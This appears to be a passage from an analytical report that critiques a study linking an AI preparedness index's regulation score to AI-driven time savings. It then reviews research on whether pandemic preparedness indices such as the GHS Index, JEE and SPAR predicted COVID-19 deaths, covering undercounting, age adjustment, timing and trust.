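In the last row, the regulation coefficient is 8.918 with a standard error of 2.689, so values between about 3.6 and 14.2 would be consistent with the data. The coefficient looks large only because the IMF stores the regulation score as a contribution to the total score, so it can't exceed 0.25. A country that scores 0.05 higher than another would be expected to save additional time worth about 0.45% of GDP. That is substantial, since the time saved across all the countries was worth 3.4% of their combined GDP in February 2026.

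The rise in R² from 0.291 to 0.440 overstates what regulation adds, because it reflects the addition of six variables. Adding regulation raised R² from 0.314 to 0.403, about nine percentage points. That increase also depends on the order in which the variables were added, and regulation might have added less if it had come after the size of the service sector. Fan and Nguyen write that regulation and economic structure together explain half the variation between countries, but the full regression explains only 44%, including the contribution of income and the growth over time.

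### Why regulation may not be the explanation

Income loses its statistical significance once regulation is added to the regression, but this doesn't show that regulation matters and income doesn't. Income and the regulation score have a correlation of 0.80, so there are few rich countries with poor scores or poor countries with good ones. This overlap, called collinearity, makes it hard to tell which of the two factors is responsible for a result, and Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that it may be why income drops out. In the third row of the table, the income coefficient is 0.070, but its uncertainty range extends up to about 0.23, more than half the coefficient's size before regulation was added.

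Collinearity usually makes effects harder to detect, so finding a clear regulation coefficient despite it is some evidence that the score contains information beyond income, though it is unclear what that information is.

Fan and Nguyen left the other three dimensions of the AIPI out of the regression because these are too closely related to income to include separately. They note, however, that digital infrastructure and others can also predict the value of saved time. Regulation is the dimension least related to income, but it correlates with the other three at between 0.86 and 0.90, so its coefficient may partly reflect good networks or good schools. The study also can't show that the AIPI as a whole predicts anything beyond what income does, because the regression never includes the whole index.

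The two indicators in Fan and Nguyen's "AI regulatory readiness" score concern digital business law and the general quality of government, not AI in particular. A country could therefore pass an excellent AI law without raising its score, or score highly with no AI law if it is well run. The study is evidence that well-governed countries gained more from AI than their incomes alone would suggest, but not that a government can increase AI use by passing AI rules.

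The relation between income and use may also be curved. In February 2026, the saved time was worth 0.1% of GDP in low-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 4.2% in high-income ones. Large economies dominate these averages, but they suggest that the gains rise steeply only at high incomes. Fan and Nguyen's regression allows only a straight-line relation with the logarithm of income. If the true relation bends upwards, the regression could attribute the extra use in rich countries to their regulation scores, since well-governed countries are mostly rich. A single elasticity of 0.7 for all countries would have the same problem and could fit middle-income countries badly.

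The outcome measure also has weaknesses. To estimate the use of all AI services, Fan and Nguyen assume that Claude has a quarter of the market for professional conversations in every country, so a country whose people prefer ChatGPT will appear to use little AI. If the true worldwide total were half as large, the regulation coefficient would also be halved, but it would be just as statistically significant. The data leave out businesses that connect to Claude through their own software, and the hours saved are Claude's own estimates.

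Anthropic's privacy rules may distort the comparison further. When a country has too few conversations about a task, Anthropic withholds the task label, so Fan and Nguyen can't count those conversations. About 26% of conversations in the country data for February 2026 lost their labels, mostly for this reason. Countries that use Claude little probably lost the largest share of labels, which would make their gains look even smaller and strengthen the apparent link with income and governance.

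Fan and Nguyen repeated the analysis with 115 countries and found a similar regulation coefficient of 8.433. For the extra 29 countries, they filled in missing wage or employment data with figures from similar countries, using American figures for Canada, for example. The similar coefficient makes it less likely that the result depends on which countries had complete labour statistics. But the usage data still come entirely from Claude, so the check can't establish whether the result holds for AI use in general.

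The regulation score did worse at predicting change. Fan and Nguyen also measured how strongly the time savings are concentrated in well-paid occupations, on a scale where 0 means they are in proportion to employment and values near 1 mean almost all go to the best-paid occupations. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Countries with better regulation scores had less concentrated gains, even after allowing for income. But neither income nor the regulation score predicted where concentration would fall over the following months. It fell faster where English is an official language, possibly because models learn more about a country's laws, schools and businesses when the documents are in English.

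Six months is a short time to look for a trend. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three weeks, the measure never changed because every conversation with a usable label fell into one occupational group. Even so, the regulation score is of little use to a government that wants to know whether AI will spread to more of the country's workers.

### Use and the capacity to handle harm

Even if the AIPI predicted AI use perfectly, it might not predict how well a country would handle harm from AI. The United Arab Emirates leads the world in AI use but scored far below Kenya for resilience in the Oxford Insights index. The resilience score has no proven link with outcomes either, but it concerns risks that usage figures leave out.

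Heavy use of AI increases exposure to faults and attacks. A hospital that relies on an AI system to schedule operations has more to lose from them than one that schedules by hand. It will cope well only if staff can notice the problem and switch to another method, and usage data don't show whether they can. Fan and Nguyen's measure has a similar gap. It counts an hour saved the same whether the worker uses it to see another patient or loses the job, and the study does not address job losses. It would also count hours saved by a fraudster as a gain.

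Using AI might also make a country safer. Officials who work with it every day may understand its faults better than officials who have only read about them, and companies with long experience of it may have better backups. To find out whether these benefits outweigh the added exposure, researchers would need data on harm, such as money lost to AI-assisted fraud or the time hospitals take to restore services after an AI failure.

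## How pandemic preparedness scores fared against COVID-19 deaths

Researchers have little data on harm from AI, but they have estimates of COVID-19 deaths for nearly every country and have compared them with readiness scores from before the pandemic. Early studies found that countries with higher scores had more deaths, while some later studies found that they had fewer. The result depends mainly on how researchers count deaths, when they stop counting and which countries they compare.

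### Three scores for outbreaks

The GHS Index groups its 140 questions into six categories. The table gives the 2019 scores and world ranks of the United States and New Zealand, from *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020).

| Category | Examples of what it covers | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
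| Prevention | Animal diseases that infect people, laboratory safety, vaccination | 83.1 (1st) | 55.0 (27th) |
| Detection and reporting | Laboratories, surveillance, trained epidemiologists | 98.2 (1st) | 36.7 (107th) |
| Rapid response | Emergency plans, exercises, public communication | 79.7 (2nd) | 58.1 (21st) |
| Health system | Hospital capacity, access to care, infection control | 73.8 (1st) | 45.2 (32nd) |
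| International norms | Reporting duties, cross-border agreements, financing | 85.3 (1st) | 59.4 (39th) |
| Risk environment | Political stability, infrastructure, inequality | 78.2 (19th) | 77.2 (23rd) |
| **Overall** | | **83.5 (1st)** | **54.0 (35th)** |

The United Kingdom came second overall with 77.9, followed by the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which each scored between 75 and 76. Most of the top 20 were rich countries, though Thailand came sixth. The index's makers labelled every country with at least 66.7 points "most prepared", although they also announced that no country was fully prepared. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that the United States scored 76.8 on the indicators related to COVID-19 alone.

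The World Health Organization (WHO) has two assessments of its own. In the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), outside experts review countries that volunteer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* that the JEE rates a country on 49 indicators, from 1 for no capacity to 5 for sustainable capacity. The WHO meant it to help countries measure their own progress, not to compare them with each other. In the other assessment, SPAR, governments rate themselves every year. Governments know things about their health services that outsiders can't see, but they also have a reason to rate themselves generously.

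### The first results

Haider and colleagues, in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' GHS Index and JEE scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, though the correlations were weak, at 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. The GHS Index accounted for about 10% of the variation in deaths and the JEE for about 14%. The two scores agree closely with each other, but anyone using either to predict deaths in those months would have got the direction wrong.

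The positive relation between the scores and deaths largely disappeared once Haider and colleagues controlled for other differences between the countries, including the share of people aged 65 or over. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with about 10% more deaths, while neither score significantly predicted deaths.

They also tested whether the scores predicted how soon a country found its first case, which is closer to what the scores measure. Until 20 February 2020, every country's first case had a link to travel from China, so they could use flight data to estimate each country's risk of importing the virus. By then 26 countries had reported a case. Import risk alone accounted for 63% of the variation in timing (33% with Nepal, an outlier, included), and the readiness scores added little. But nobody knows when the first infected traveller reached each country, so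 a late first report could mean slow detection or a late arrival. This makes the timing of first reports a weak test of a country's ability to detect an outbreak.

Abbey and colleagues found a similar pattern among 36 OECD countries, using figures as of 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first and Australia second, while the United States was 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. Countries with higher GHS Index scores tended to do worse in this combined ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.41.

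Some of the data behind this ranking were poor. Norway's recovery rate was 0.39%, probably because it wasn't reporting recoveries, and New Zealand's was an impossible 124%. Including case rates also penalises countries that test more, since testing finds more cases. Iceland had carried out the most tests per person and had the second-highest case rate. Still, the finding doesn't depend on these measures, because ranking the countries by deaths alone gives almost the same correlation, −0.40.

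The United States also has readiness scores for individual states. Keim and Lovallo (2021), in *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index as a Predictor*, compared one of these scores with excess deaths in the 50 states and Puerto Rico from March to August 2020. They found no significant association for the index as a whole or for any of its six parts.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* that early analyses of SPAR gave the same odd result as those of the GHS Index and the JEE. By late 2020, these analyses together seemed to show that readiness scores were useless or worse, but most of them relied on reported deaths from the first few months and shared the flaws in those figures.

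### Undercounting and age

A country has to identify a COVID-19 death before it can report it, which takes laboratories, trained staff and a working system for registering deaths. Much of this also raises a country's readiness score. A country with a high score would therefore probably report more deaths even if the virus killed the same share of people everywhere. If COVID-19 killed 200 in every 100,000 people in each of two countries, but one identified 75% of these deaths and the other 9%, they would report 150 and 18 deaths per 100,000. The country with better records would appear to have a death rate about eight times as high.

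These percentages are realistic. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) divided reported deaths up to the end of 2021 by estimates of all COVID-19 deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). High-income countries had reported about 75% of their estimated COVID-19 deaths, sub-Saharan Africa 9% and the world as a whole 39%. Among countries with the same income per head, a 10% higher GHS score was associated with a death count about 11% more complete.

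One weakness of the evidence linking scores to complete death records is that it depends on IHME's model of how many people died. When Ledesma and colleagues compared reported deaths with excess mortality instead, the association with the GHS Index appeared in IHME's data but not in estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. Poor countries almost certainly missed more deaths than rich ones, but it is less certain that the index adds much to income as a predictor of how many deaths a country missed.

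Age causes a similar distortion. In the WHO's data, about 80% of COVID-19 deaths were among people aged 60 or over. Countries with high readiness scores tend to be rich, and rich countries tend to have older populations. They would probably lose more people than a young country in an equally severe outbreak, even with equally good care.

The 2024 study shows how much these two problems matter. Ledesma and colleagues ran the same analysis with reported deaths, with IHME's estimates of total deaths, and then with those estimates adjusted for age. For each country, they counted deaths from the first reported case to a date before vaccines were widely available. The table shows how much higher or lower the death rate was for a 10% higher score, such as 55 instead of 50, holding income constant.

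| Death rate | GHS Index, first 100 days | GHS Index, first 300 days | JEE, first 100 days | JEE, first 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | +3% | +9% | +1% | +6% |
| Estimated total deaths | −7% | −1% | −13% | −8% |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | −16% | −10% | −19% | −15% |

In every column, the direction of the association depends on how deaths are measured. Higher scores go with slightly more reported deaths, though none of those figures differs clearly from zero. Correcting for undercounting reverses this, so that higher scores go with fewer deaths. Also adjusting for age strengthens the association enough to make it statistically significant, or borderline for the GHS Index at 300 days.

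Markovic and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, reached a similar explanation using a different method. They measured disease severity among known first-wave cases in 85 countries. Before adjustment, higher GHS scores were associated with more severe disease. This would be strange if taken literally, since it suggests that patients were more likely to die in better-equipped hospitals. Most of the association disappeared when they adjusted for age, wealth, chronic illness and the date the epidemic began, and age had by far the largest effect. Countries with higher scores also had fewer excess deaths that they had not attributed to COVID-19, as one would expect if they were better at identifying the cause of death.

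Reported infections raise the same problem, because countries that test more find more infections. Lee and colleagues found that, among 96 countries, those with higher JEE scores tended to have reported more infections per million people by July 2021, and they suspect that better testing is the reason. Their COVID-19 figures need caution, however, because their data summary lists a maximum of more than three million deaths per million people, so some of the labels must be wrong.

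They also compared the JEE with deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 2018 and found that higher scores went with fewer deaths. The JEE might be better suited to familiar diseases than to a new virus. But the analysis doesn't adjust for income, and some JEE scores date from after 2018, so the result could just reflect better health in richer countries.

### The date of the count

The result can also reverse without any correction for undercounting or age. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, chose 20 large European countries that had fairly good records and similar age structures. He compared their 2019 scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per head at four dates:

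| Date | Correlation between GHS score and reported deaths per head |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The scores didn't change between these dates, but the countries' relative death rates did. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had four of the five lowest death rates in July 2020 and four of the five highest a year later. All four had fairly low scores, and Bulgaria's was the lowest of the 20. In the early months, a country's death rate probably depended largely on how soon the virus arrived in large numbers, which a readiness score isn't designed to predict. As exposure evened out, differences in health systems and in how people and governments responded had more time to affect death rates. Vaccination also began during this period, so part of the later correlation may reflect how many people each country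 vaccinated.

Early judgements of Vietnam had the same problem. Commentators praised its response because it had very few cases despite a middling score of 49.1. Goldschmidt notes that its daily case count stayed mostly in single digits until April 2021, but exceeded 13,000 by September, after the more contagious Delta variant arrived. Postponing infections until vaccines existed may well have saved many lives, but a ranking from mid-2020 couldn't show how Vietnam would cope with a large outbreak.

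The US states followed a similar course within a single year. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, divided 2020 into three periods. For each extra point on the index that Keim and Lovallo had tested, a state had 21 more excess deaths per 100,000 people from March to May, 19 fewer from June to early October, and 17 fewer from then until late December. Higher scores on a second index, from the health organisation Trust for America's Health, also went with more excess deaths in the first period and fewer in the other two. Boyce attributes this pattern to the virus first reaching the Northeast and Midwest, where many states had above-average scores.

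Only one of these six results, the reduction of 19 deaths in the middle period, was statistically significant, so together they are weak evidence that the state scores predict anything. A real relationship would also have been hard to detect, because the first index ranged only from 5.7 to 7.5 across all the states. Boyce did not adjust for age or income, so even the significant result may have another cause.

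Because of these changes over time, counting the studies on each side is a poor way to settle the matter. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025), a review of research published up to mid-2024, found 12 studies that compared the GHS Index with mortality. Seven associated higher scores with more deaths, three with fewer deaths, and three found no significant association. (One study appears twice because its result reversed during the pandemic.) The majority is weaker evidence against the index than it appears, because studies that use similar early figures share the same errors. Goldschmidt lists six analyses from March to October 2020, all of which found that countries with higher scores did worse, but together they are not much stronger evidence than one of them alone.

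Goldschmidt's own figures come close to a proper test of prediction, because the scores were public before the pandemic. A correlation of −0.71 is strong by the standards of this field. But income per head in 2019 predicted excess mortality just as well. By July 2021, its correlation with excess mortality was −0.71, compared with −0.69 for the GHS score. He did not put both into one regression, and 20 countries would probably be too few to separate their effects. The result is good evidence that the index predicted excess mortality within Europe, but it doesn't show that the index improved on predictions from income alone.

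### The comparative mortality ratio

The most favourable worldwide result for the GHS Index comes from the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, which covers 183 countries. They tried to solve the problems of undercounting and age together. To deal with undercounting, they used IHME's estimates of excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, which don't require anyone to diagnose COVID-19. To deal with age, they calculated a comparative mortality ratio (CMR) for each country:

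CMR = excess deaths / Σ (*u*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the COVID-19 death rate for age group *i* in a reference country, and *p*ᵢ is the number of people in that age group in the country under study. The sum is the number of deaths the country under study would have had if each of its age groups had died at the reference country's rate. A CMR of 1 means the country had that many deaths, and a CMR of 2 means it had twice as many.

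This invented example has only two age groups. In the reference country, COVID-19 killed 1,400 in every 100,000 people aged 65 or over and 100 in every 100,000 younger people.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| People aged 65 or over | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Expected deaths, 65 or over | 28,000 | 5,600 |
| Expected deaths, under 65 | 8,000 | 9,600 |
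| Total expected deaths | 36,000 | 15,200 |
| Actual excess deaths | 27,000 | 22,800 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 270 | 228 |
| **CMR** | **0.75** | **1.50** |

The younger country had a lower ordinary death rate than the older one. But because it had so few old people, it was expected to lose only about 15,000 people, and it lost 50% more than that. The older country lost 25% fewer people than expected, so its CMR is half the younger country's.

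Ledesma and colleagues used the United States as the reference country. CMRs ranged from −0.33, in a country where fewer people died than in normal years, to 14.3, with a population-weighted average of 1.79. Replacing reported deaths with IHME's excess mortality estimates, before adjusting for age, left no clear relation with the GHS Index, as the correlation was 0.11 and not statistically significant. With the age-adjusted CMRs, the correlation became −0.39, meaning that higher scores went with fewer deaths.

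A correlation of −0.39 means that the scores account for only about 15% of the variation in CMRs between countries. The United States, for example, still had the highest score in the world, but its CMR was the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries.

Before adjusting for income, each five-point increase in GHS Index score was associated with a 0.29 lower CMR. After adjusting for income per head, the difference was 0.21, with an uncertainty range from 0.06 to 0.37, so income explained about a quarter of the original association. A country that scored 20 points more than another with the same income would still be expected to have a CMR about 0.84 lower, which is nearly half the world average. Taken at face value, this is evidence of incremental validity, which Goldschmidt's comparison couldn't establish.

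### How far to trust that result

The main analysis uses the 2021 edition of the GHS Index, which can't count as a forecast because it was published near the end of the two years over which the study counted deaths. Ledesma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the 2019 edition and got nearly identical results, which mostly resolves the timing problem.

More seriously, the result depends on whose estimates of excess mortality one uses. The coefficient for every five points was −0.21 with IHME's estimates, 0.07 with the WHO's, and 0.01 with those of *The Economist*. The last two cannot be distinguished from zero. The association is fragile because it appears in only one of three data sets meant to measure the same thing.

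The three sources disagree most about low-scoring countries, which matter most for this test. For countries with GHS scores below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. If IHME is right, many more people died in low-scoring countries than the WHO estimates, and the index looks like a much better predictor of deaths.

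Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths. CMRs based on those two sources correlate moderately with reported COVID-19 deaths, while CMRs based on IHME's estimates don't correlate with them at all. Ledesma and colleagues also cite a study of bodies in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures. That is a reasonable argument for raising the estimates in countries like Zambia, but it doesn't show that IHME raised each country's estimate by the right amount. If a model assigns more deaths to countries with weak health systems because it was built on the assumption that weak systems lead to more deaths, its estimates will correlate negatively with the GHS Index whether or not those additional deaths occurred.

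The choice of reference country raises a smaller doubt. Replacing the United States with any of 21 other countries made almost no difference, since the resulting CMRs correlated at 0.98 or more. But all 22 countries are in Europe, North America or north-east Asia. Some evidence suggests that deaths in poorer countries were less concentrated among the old. If so, using a rich reference country would make expected deaths too low in young, poor populations and their CMRs too high. Since these countries mostly have low GHS scores, the index would look more predictive than it was.

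Three of the study's eight authors worked at NTI, which publishes the index, and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped write the index's reports. To their credit, they published the results that went against the index. But they write that their analysis "confirms" that greater preparedness was associated with fewer deaths, and one data set out of three isn't enough to confirm that.

After adjustment for age and income, none of the three data sets shows clearly more deaths in countries with higher scores. The data therefore do not support the early impression that well-prepared countries did worse, and only one data set supports the claim that they did better.

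### Countries with similar incomes

Using only countries that record their deaths avoids the argument about models. Jang and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of 59 countries with complete monthly figures from 2015 to 2024. They estimated how many people would have died each year if the 2015 to 2019 trend had continued, and expressed excess deaths as a share of that number. This partly accounts for age, because an older population has more expected deaths.

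Some COVID-19 deaths may still have gone uncounted in these data. In 2020 and 2021, deaths that governments had not attributed to COVID-19 were about 10% above normal in the typical emerging economy but close to normal in advanced ones. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to disrupted health care, though uncounted COVID-19 deaths would produce the same pattern. Their main measure captures both kinds of death because it includes deaths from every cause.

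Advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the GHS Index and emerging economies 47.4, and the emerging economies had more excess deaths in both years. This difference between the groups accounted for much of the association between scores and deaths. The association was not statistically significant within either group in most years. From 2022 onwards, it was weak even across all 59 countries, and by then excess mortality had fallen almost everywhere.

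This result is hard to blame on bad death records, but the sample has its own bias. Countries with complete records are mostly rich or middle-income, so the study can hardly speak for the poorest countries, where a first laboratory or a basic surveillance system might make the most difference. The 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues does include them, and it hints at an association among countries with similar incomes. In the period before vaccines, a 10% higher GHS score went with these differences in age-adjusted death rates:

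| Income group | Difference in death rate | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −10% | −20% to +1% |
| Lower-middle | −22% | −40% to +1% |
| Upper-middle | −9% | −26% to +12% |
| High | −13% | −25% to +1% |

None of the four results is statistically significant alone, but all point in the same direction, which would be somewhat surprising if the index had no relation to deaths within income groups. The figures for poorer countries depend on IHME's models. High-income countries have better records, so their figure depends less on the models, and it is consistent with a modest benefit that Jang and colleagues could have missed because their groups were small.

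### Which version of "the rankings failed" survives

Countries with better preparedness scores tended to report more COVID-19 deaths in the first half of 2020, but largely because they also counted deaths better, had older populations and had earlier outbreaks. The pattern doesn't show that they actually fared worse, or that laboratories and emergency plans were harmful or a waste of money.

The scores were related to deaths in some groups of countries. In Europe, the 2019 GHS scores predicted the death toll by the end of 2021 fairly well, and in the 59 countries with complete records, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in the two worst years. Whether the scores were related to deaths worldwide is still an open question, because the answer depends on which estimate is used for deaths in countries that don't register them.

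Nobody has reliably shown that the GHS Index predicts deaths better than income per head does. The coefficient of −0.21 is the best evidence that it does, but the association disappears with the death estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*. In the studies with better death records, the index either did no better than income or lost most of its association with deaths among countries at a similar stage of development. There is less evidence for the JEE. Its age-adjusted results look slightly stronger than those of the GHS Index, but they come from the same IHME estimates and from fewer countries, all of which had volunteered for a review. In 2019, a table of national incomes could have predicted which European countries would lose the most people in a pandemic about as well as the GHS Index.

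## What the pandemic scores left out, and the defence of them

In 2019 the GHS Index gave the United States the world's highest score for detecting outbreaks, partly for its programmes to train epidemiologists. Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) write in *Explaining covid-19 performance* that once the pandemic began, political intervention kept the country's main public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, from applying that expertise. The index correctly recorded that the country had epidemiologists, but none of its questions could establish whether politicians would listen to them.

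Capacities go unused for other reasons too. American states adopted different control strategies, and early rules slowed the use of diagnostic equipment (Ledesma and colleagues, 2023). In the United Kingdom, which ranked second, politicians and civil servants gave much of their attention to leaving the European Union. The public may also distrust official advice, or be unable to afford to follow it. A testing programme achieves little if people who test positive lose wages by staying at home. Ghana and Ukraine gave infected people economic or medical support so that they could isolate, according to *Global Health Security Index*, the report on the index's second edition (Bell and Nuzzo, 2021).

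Explanations like these are easy to find once a country has done badly, so a better check is whether trust, leadership or the quality of government is associated with better results across many countries.

### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using IHME's estimates of infections and deaths. They studied two outcomes separately. One was infections per person, which depends on whether people avoid catching the virus. The other was the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, which depends more on age, health and medical care.

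Bollyky and colleagues first estimated what each country's figures would have been if it had been average in ways that governments can't easily change. For infections, these included season, altitude, population density and income. For the fatality ratio, they included age and income, along with some factors that policy can influence, such as smoking, body weight and air pollution. The researchers then compared the adjusted figures with 28 indicators, one at a time. With so many comparisons, one or two would pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck, so they set a much stricter threshold.

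Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE was associated with either outcome, and nor were their components. Hospital beds, health spending and broader measures of health care did no better. Trust did, at least for infections:

| Indicator | Share of the variation in infections it accounted for | Estimated fall in world infections if every country had at least the trust found at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
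| Trust in government | 7.4% | 12.9% (range 5.7% to 17.8%) |
| Trust between people | 16.5% | 40.3% (range 24.3% to 51.4%) |

Less corrupt countries also had fewer infections, though the association was smaller. Neither corruption nor either kind of trust was related to the fatality ratio. That makes sense if trust works mainly by changing behaviour, since it may make someone more likely to wear a mask but won't help much once they are in intensive care. Among richer countries, those with more trust and less corruption also vaccinated more of their people.

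The 40.3% figure depends on the assumption that trust causes the difference, as Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge. Trust between people tends to be low where incomes are unequal and governments corrupt, and testing one indicator at a time can't separate the effects of these factors. Some of the surveys date from 2020 and 2021, so a government that handled the pandemic well may have gained trust as a result. The infection figures are also uncertain. They range from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan, where the estimate must depend heavily on modelling. Even with both kinds of trust included, about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

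Bollyky and colleagues found no association for the readiness scores, but that result also calls for caution, because Ledesma and colleagues found one using death estimates from the same institute. Bollyky and colleagues removed the influence of income from the outcomes but not from the scores, which makes any score that rises with income look somewhat weaker than it would in a regression that included both income and the score. They also adjusted for more factors than Ledesma and colleagues did, and split the death toll in two. The GHS Index's apparent success therefore depends on how researchers adjust the figures as well as on whose figures they use.

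### Government effectiveness and emergency exercises

Ledesma and colleagues tested the parts of the GHS Index separately against the comparative mortality ratio (CMR), their age-adjusted measure of excess deaths. Negative figures mean that higher scores went with fewer deaths.

| Part of the 2021 index | Correlation with CMR | Difference in CMR for 5 extra points, holding income constant | Uncertainty range |
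|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 | −0.30 | −0.46 to −0.15 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.00 |
| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.02 |
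| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.16 to 0.04 |

Government effectiveness, meaning how well a government makes and carries out policy, accounts for about 36% of the variation in CMRs. The whole index accounts for only 15%, so averaging this item with the others made the prediction worse. Government effectiveness belongs to the risk environment category, the only category still associated with deaths when Ledesma and colleagues used the WHO's and *The Economist*'s estimates instead.

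Little in that category is specific to epidemics. A government that runs schools and collects taxes competently will probably also buy protective equipment and organise vaccinations competently. The table is therefore stronger evidence that general state capacity mattered than that readiness, as most of the index defines it, did. The same may be true of AI, because government effectiveness also goes into the AIPI's regulation score, the part of that index that predicted AI use beyond what income did. A new readiness score should have to improve on government effectiveness as well as income per head as a predictor.

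There are two reasons for caution about government effectiveness. Bollyky and colleagues included a similar measure and found no significant association with infections or the fatality ratio. The 2021 index also isn't independent of the pandemic. According to the GHS Index website, its developers looked for variables that tracked excess deaths from COVID-19 before publishing it, and added measures that the 2019 edition lacked. This could explain part of the fit, but probably not a large part, since the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

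The low figures for exercises and emergency operations don't show that rehearsing for an epidemic is useless. *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019), the report on the first edition, says that several questions ask whether a country regularly tests a capacity and has shown that it works. But researchers who rely on public documents can usually establish only that a government held an exercise. They can't tell an easy exercise from a hard one that exposed a failure, or find out whether anyone fixed the failure afterwards.

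The scores for exercises are also crude. In India's GHS Index profile, the score for exercises rises from 0 in 2019 to 25 in 2021, against a world average of 21.1. When most countries score near the bottom and scores move in large steps, even a useful activity may show only a weak correlation.

With income held constant, the estimate for exercises is slightly larger than the one for emergency planning, but far less certain. At that rate, a 25-point rise like India's would go with a CMR 0.55 lower. The uncertainty range runs from 1.45 lower to 0.30 higher, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or with none.

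Another item shows how simple correlations can mislead. Countries that scored higher for completing outside reviews of their health and veterinary services had somewhat more excess deaths, with a correlation of 0.17. The reviews are very unlikely to have caused these deaths. Poorer countries may be more likely to undergo reviews, since the association almost disappears once income is held constant. The results for exercises could be similarly biased if international agencies organise them where health systems are weakest.

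### Explanations from the indices' critics

Baum and colleagues propose ten factors that might explain why the GHS Index did badly at ranking countries. A few concern exposure. Island states could close their borders, while countries with busy international airports faced a greater risk of spread. Others, such as political leadership, concern whether countries apply the capacities they have. Several, such as sick pay, inequality and the strength of civil society, concern whether people can protect themselves. In Cape Town, for instance, neighbourhood networks organised over social media to soften the effects of lockdown and reduce local transmission.

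The list is a useful guide to what a score might include, but Baum and colleagues support it mostly with examples, which don't always agree. They suggest that centralised government helped New Zealand and Vietnam, yet they also count Australia, a federation, among the countries that were relatively well prepared. With ten factors to choose from, one can explain almost any result afterwards. They also warn that an index may look partisan if it marks down a country for its leaders, and that low-scoring governments will attack it.

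Satria and Tsai (2025), in *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19*, argue instead that cases and deaths are too narrow a test of the scores that governments give themselves. For 80 countries in 2021, they built a "resilience score" that combined how far society had reopened, how severe the epidemic was, and quality of life. After they adjusted for civil liberties and government effectiveness, countries with higher SPAR scores had better overall resilience scores, but of the three parts, only quality of life was significantly associated with SPAR.

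Satria and Tsai conclude that SPAR reflects a country's resilience from a social perspective. A simpler reading is that SPAR reflects development. Their quality-of-life measure consists of the Human Development Index, a happiness survey, a peace index and economic growth. Most of these would have favoured the same countries without a pandemic, and the analysis doesn't adjust for income per head. It also uses SPAR scores and outcomes from the same year, so it can't show that SPAR predicts outcomes. Their proposal to score governments on whether they discuss the trade-offs of epidemic policy with the public may be good, but the study doesn't test it.

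*Learning from COVID-19* (Santalucia, Sorrentino and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of SPAR, in which countries score themselves. Higher scores generally went with fewer cases and deaths, although the association faded over time and some high-scoring countries had many deaths. The review also describes a weakness of self-assessment. During 2020, many middle-income countries raised their scores, while some rich countries lowered theirs for risk communication and emergency planning. Santalucia and colleagues suspect that the rich countries had begun to judge themselves more strictly, in which case their scores fell without any loss of capacity.

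### Necessary but not sufficient

Stoto and colleagues accept that the indices miss leadership and trust. They defend the indices by arguing that laboratories, plans and trained staff are "necessary but not sufficient" for a good response.

Researchers can check the consequences of that claim. Suppose, in an invented example, that laboratories save lives only where governments use them well. The figures are deaths per 100,000 people.

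| | Government uses what it has badly | Government uses what it has well |
|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | 300 | 300 |
| Many laboratories | 300 | 100 |

Laboratories here are necessary but not sufficient for a low death rate. If the four groups contain equal numbers of countries, the correlation between laboratories and deaths is still −0.58. If only one in ten of the well-equipped countries used its laboratories well, the correlation would be −0.23. "Necessary but not sufficient" can therefore explain a weak correlation, but a necessary capacity should still show some relation to deaths unless almost no country uses it or the countries that have it face greater exposure.

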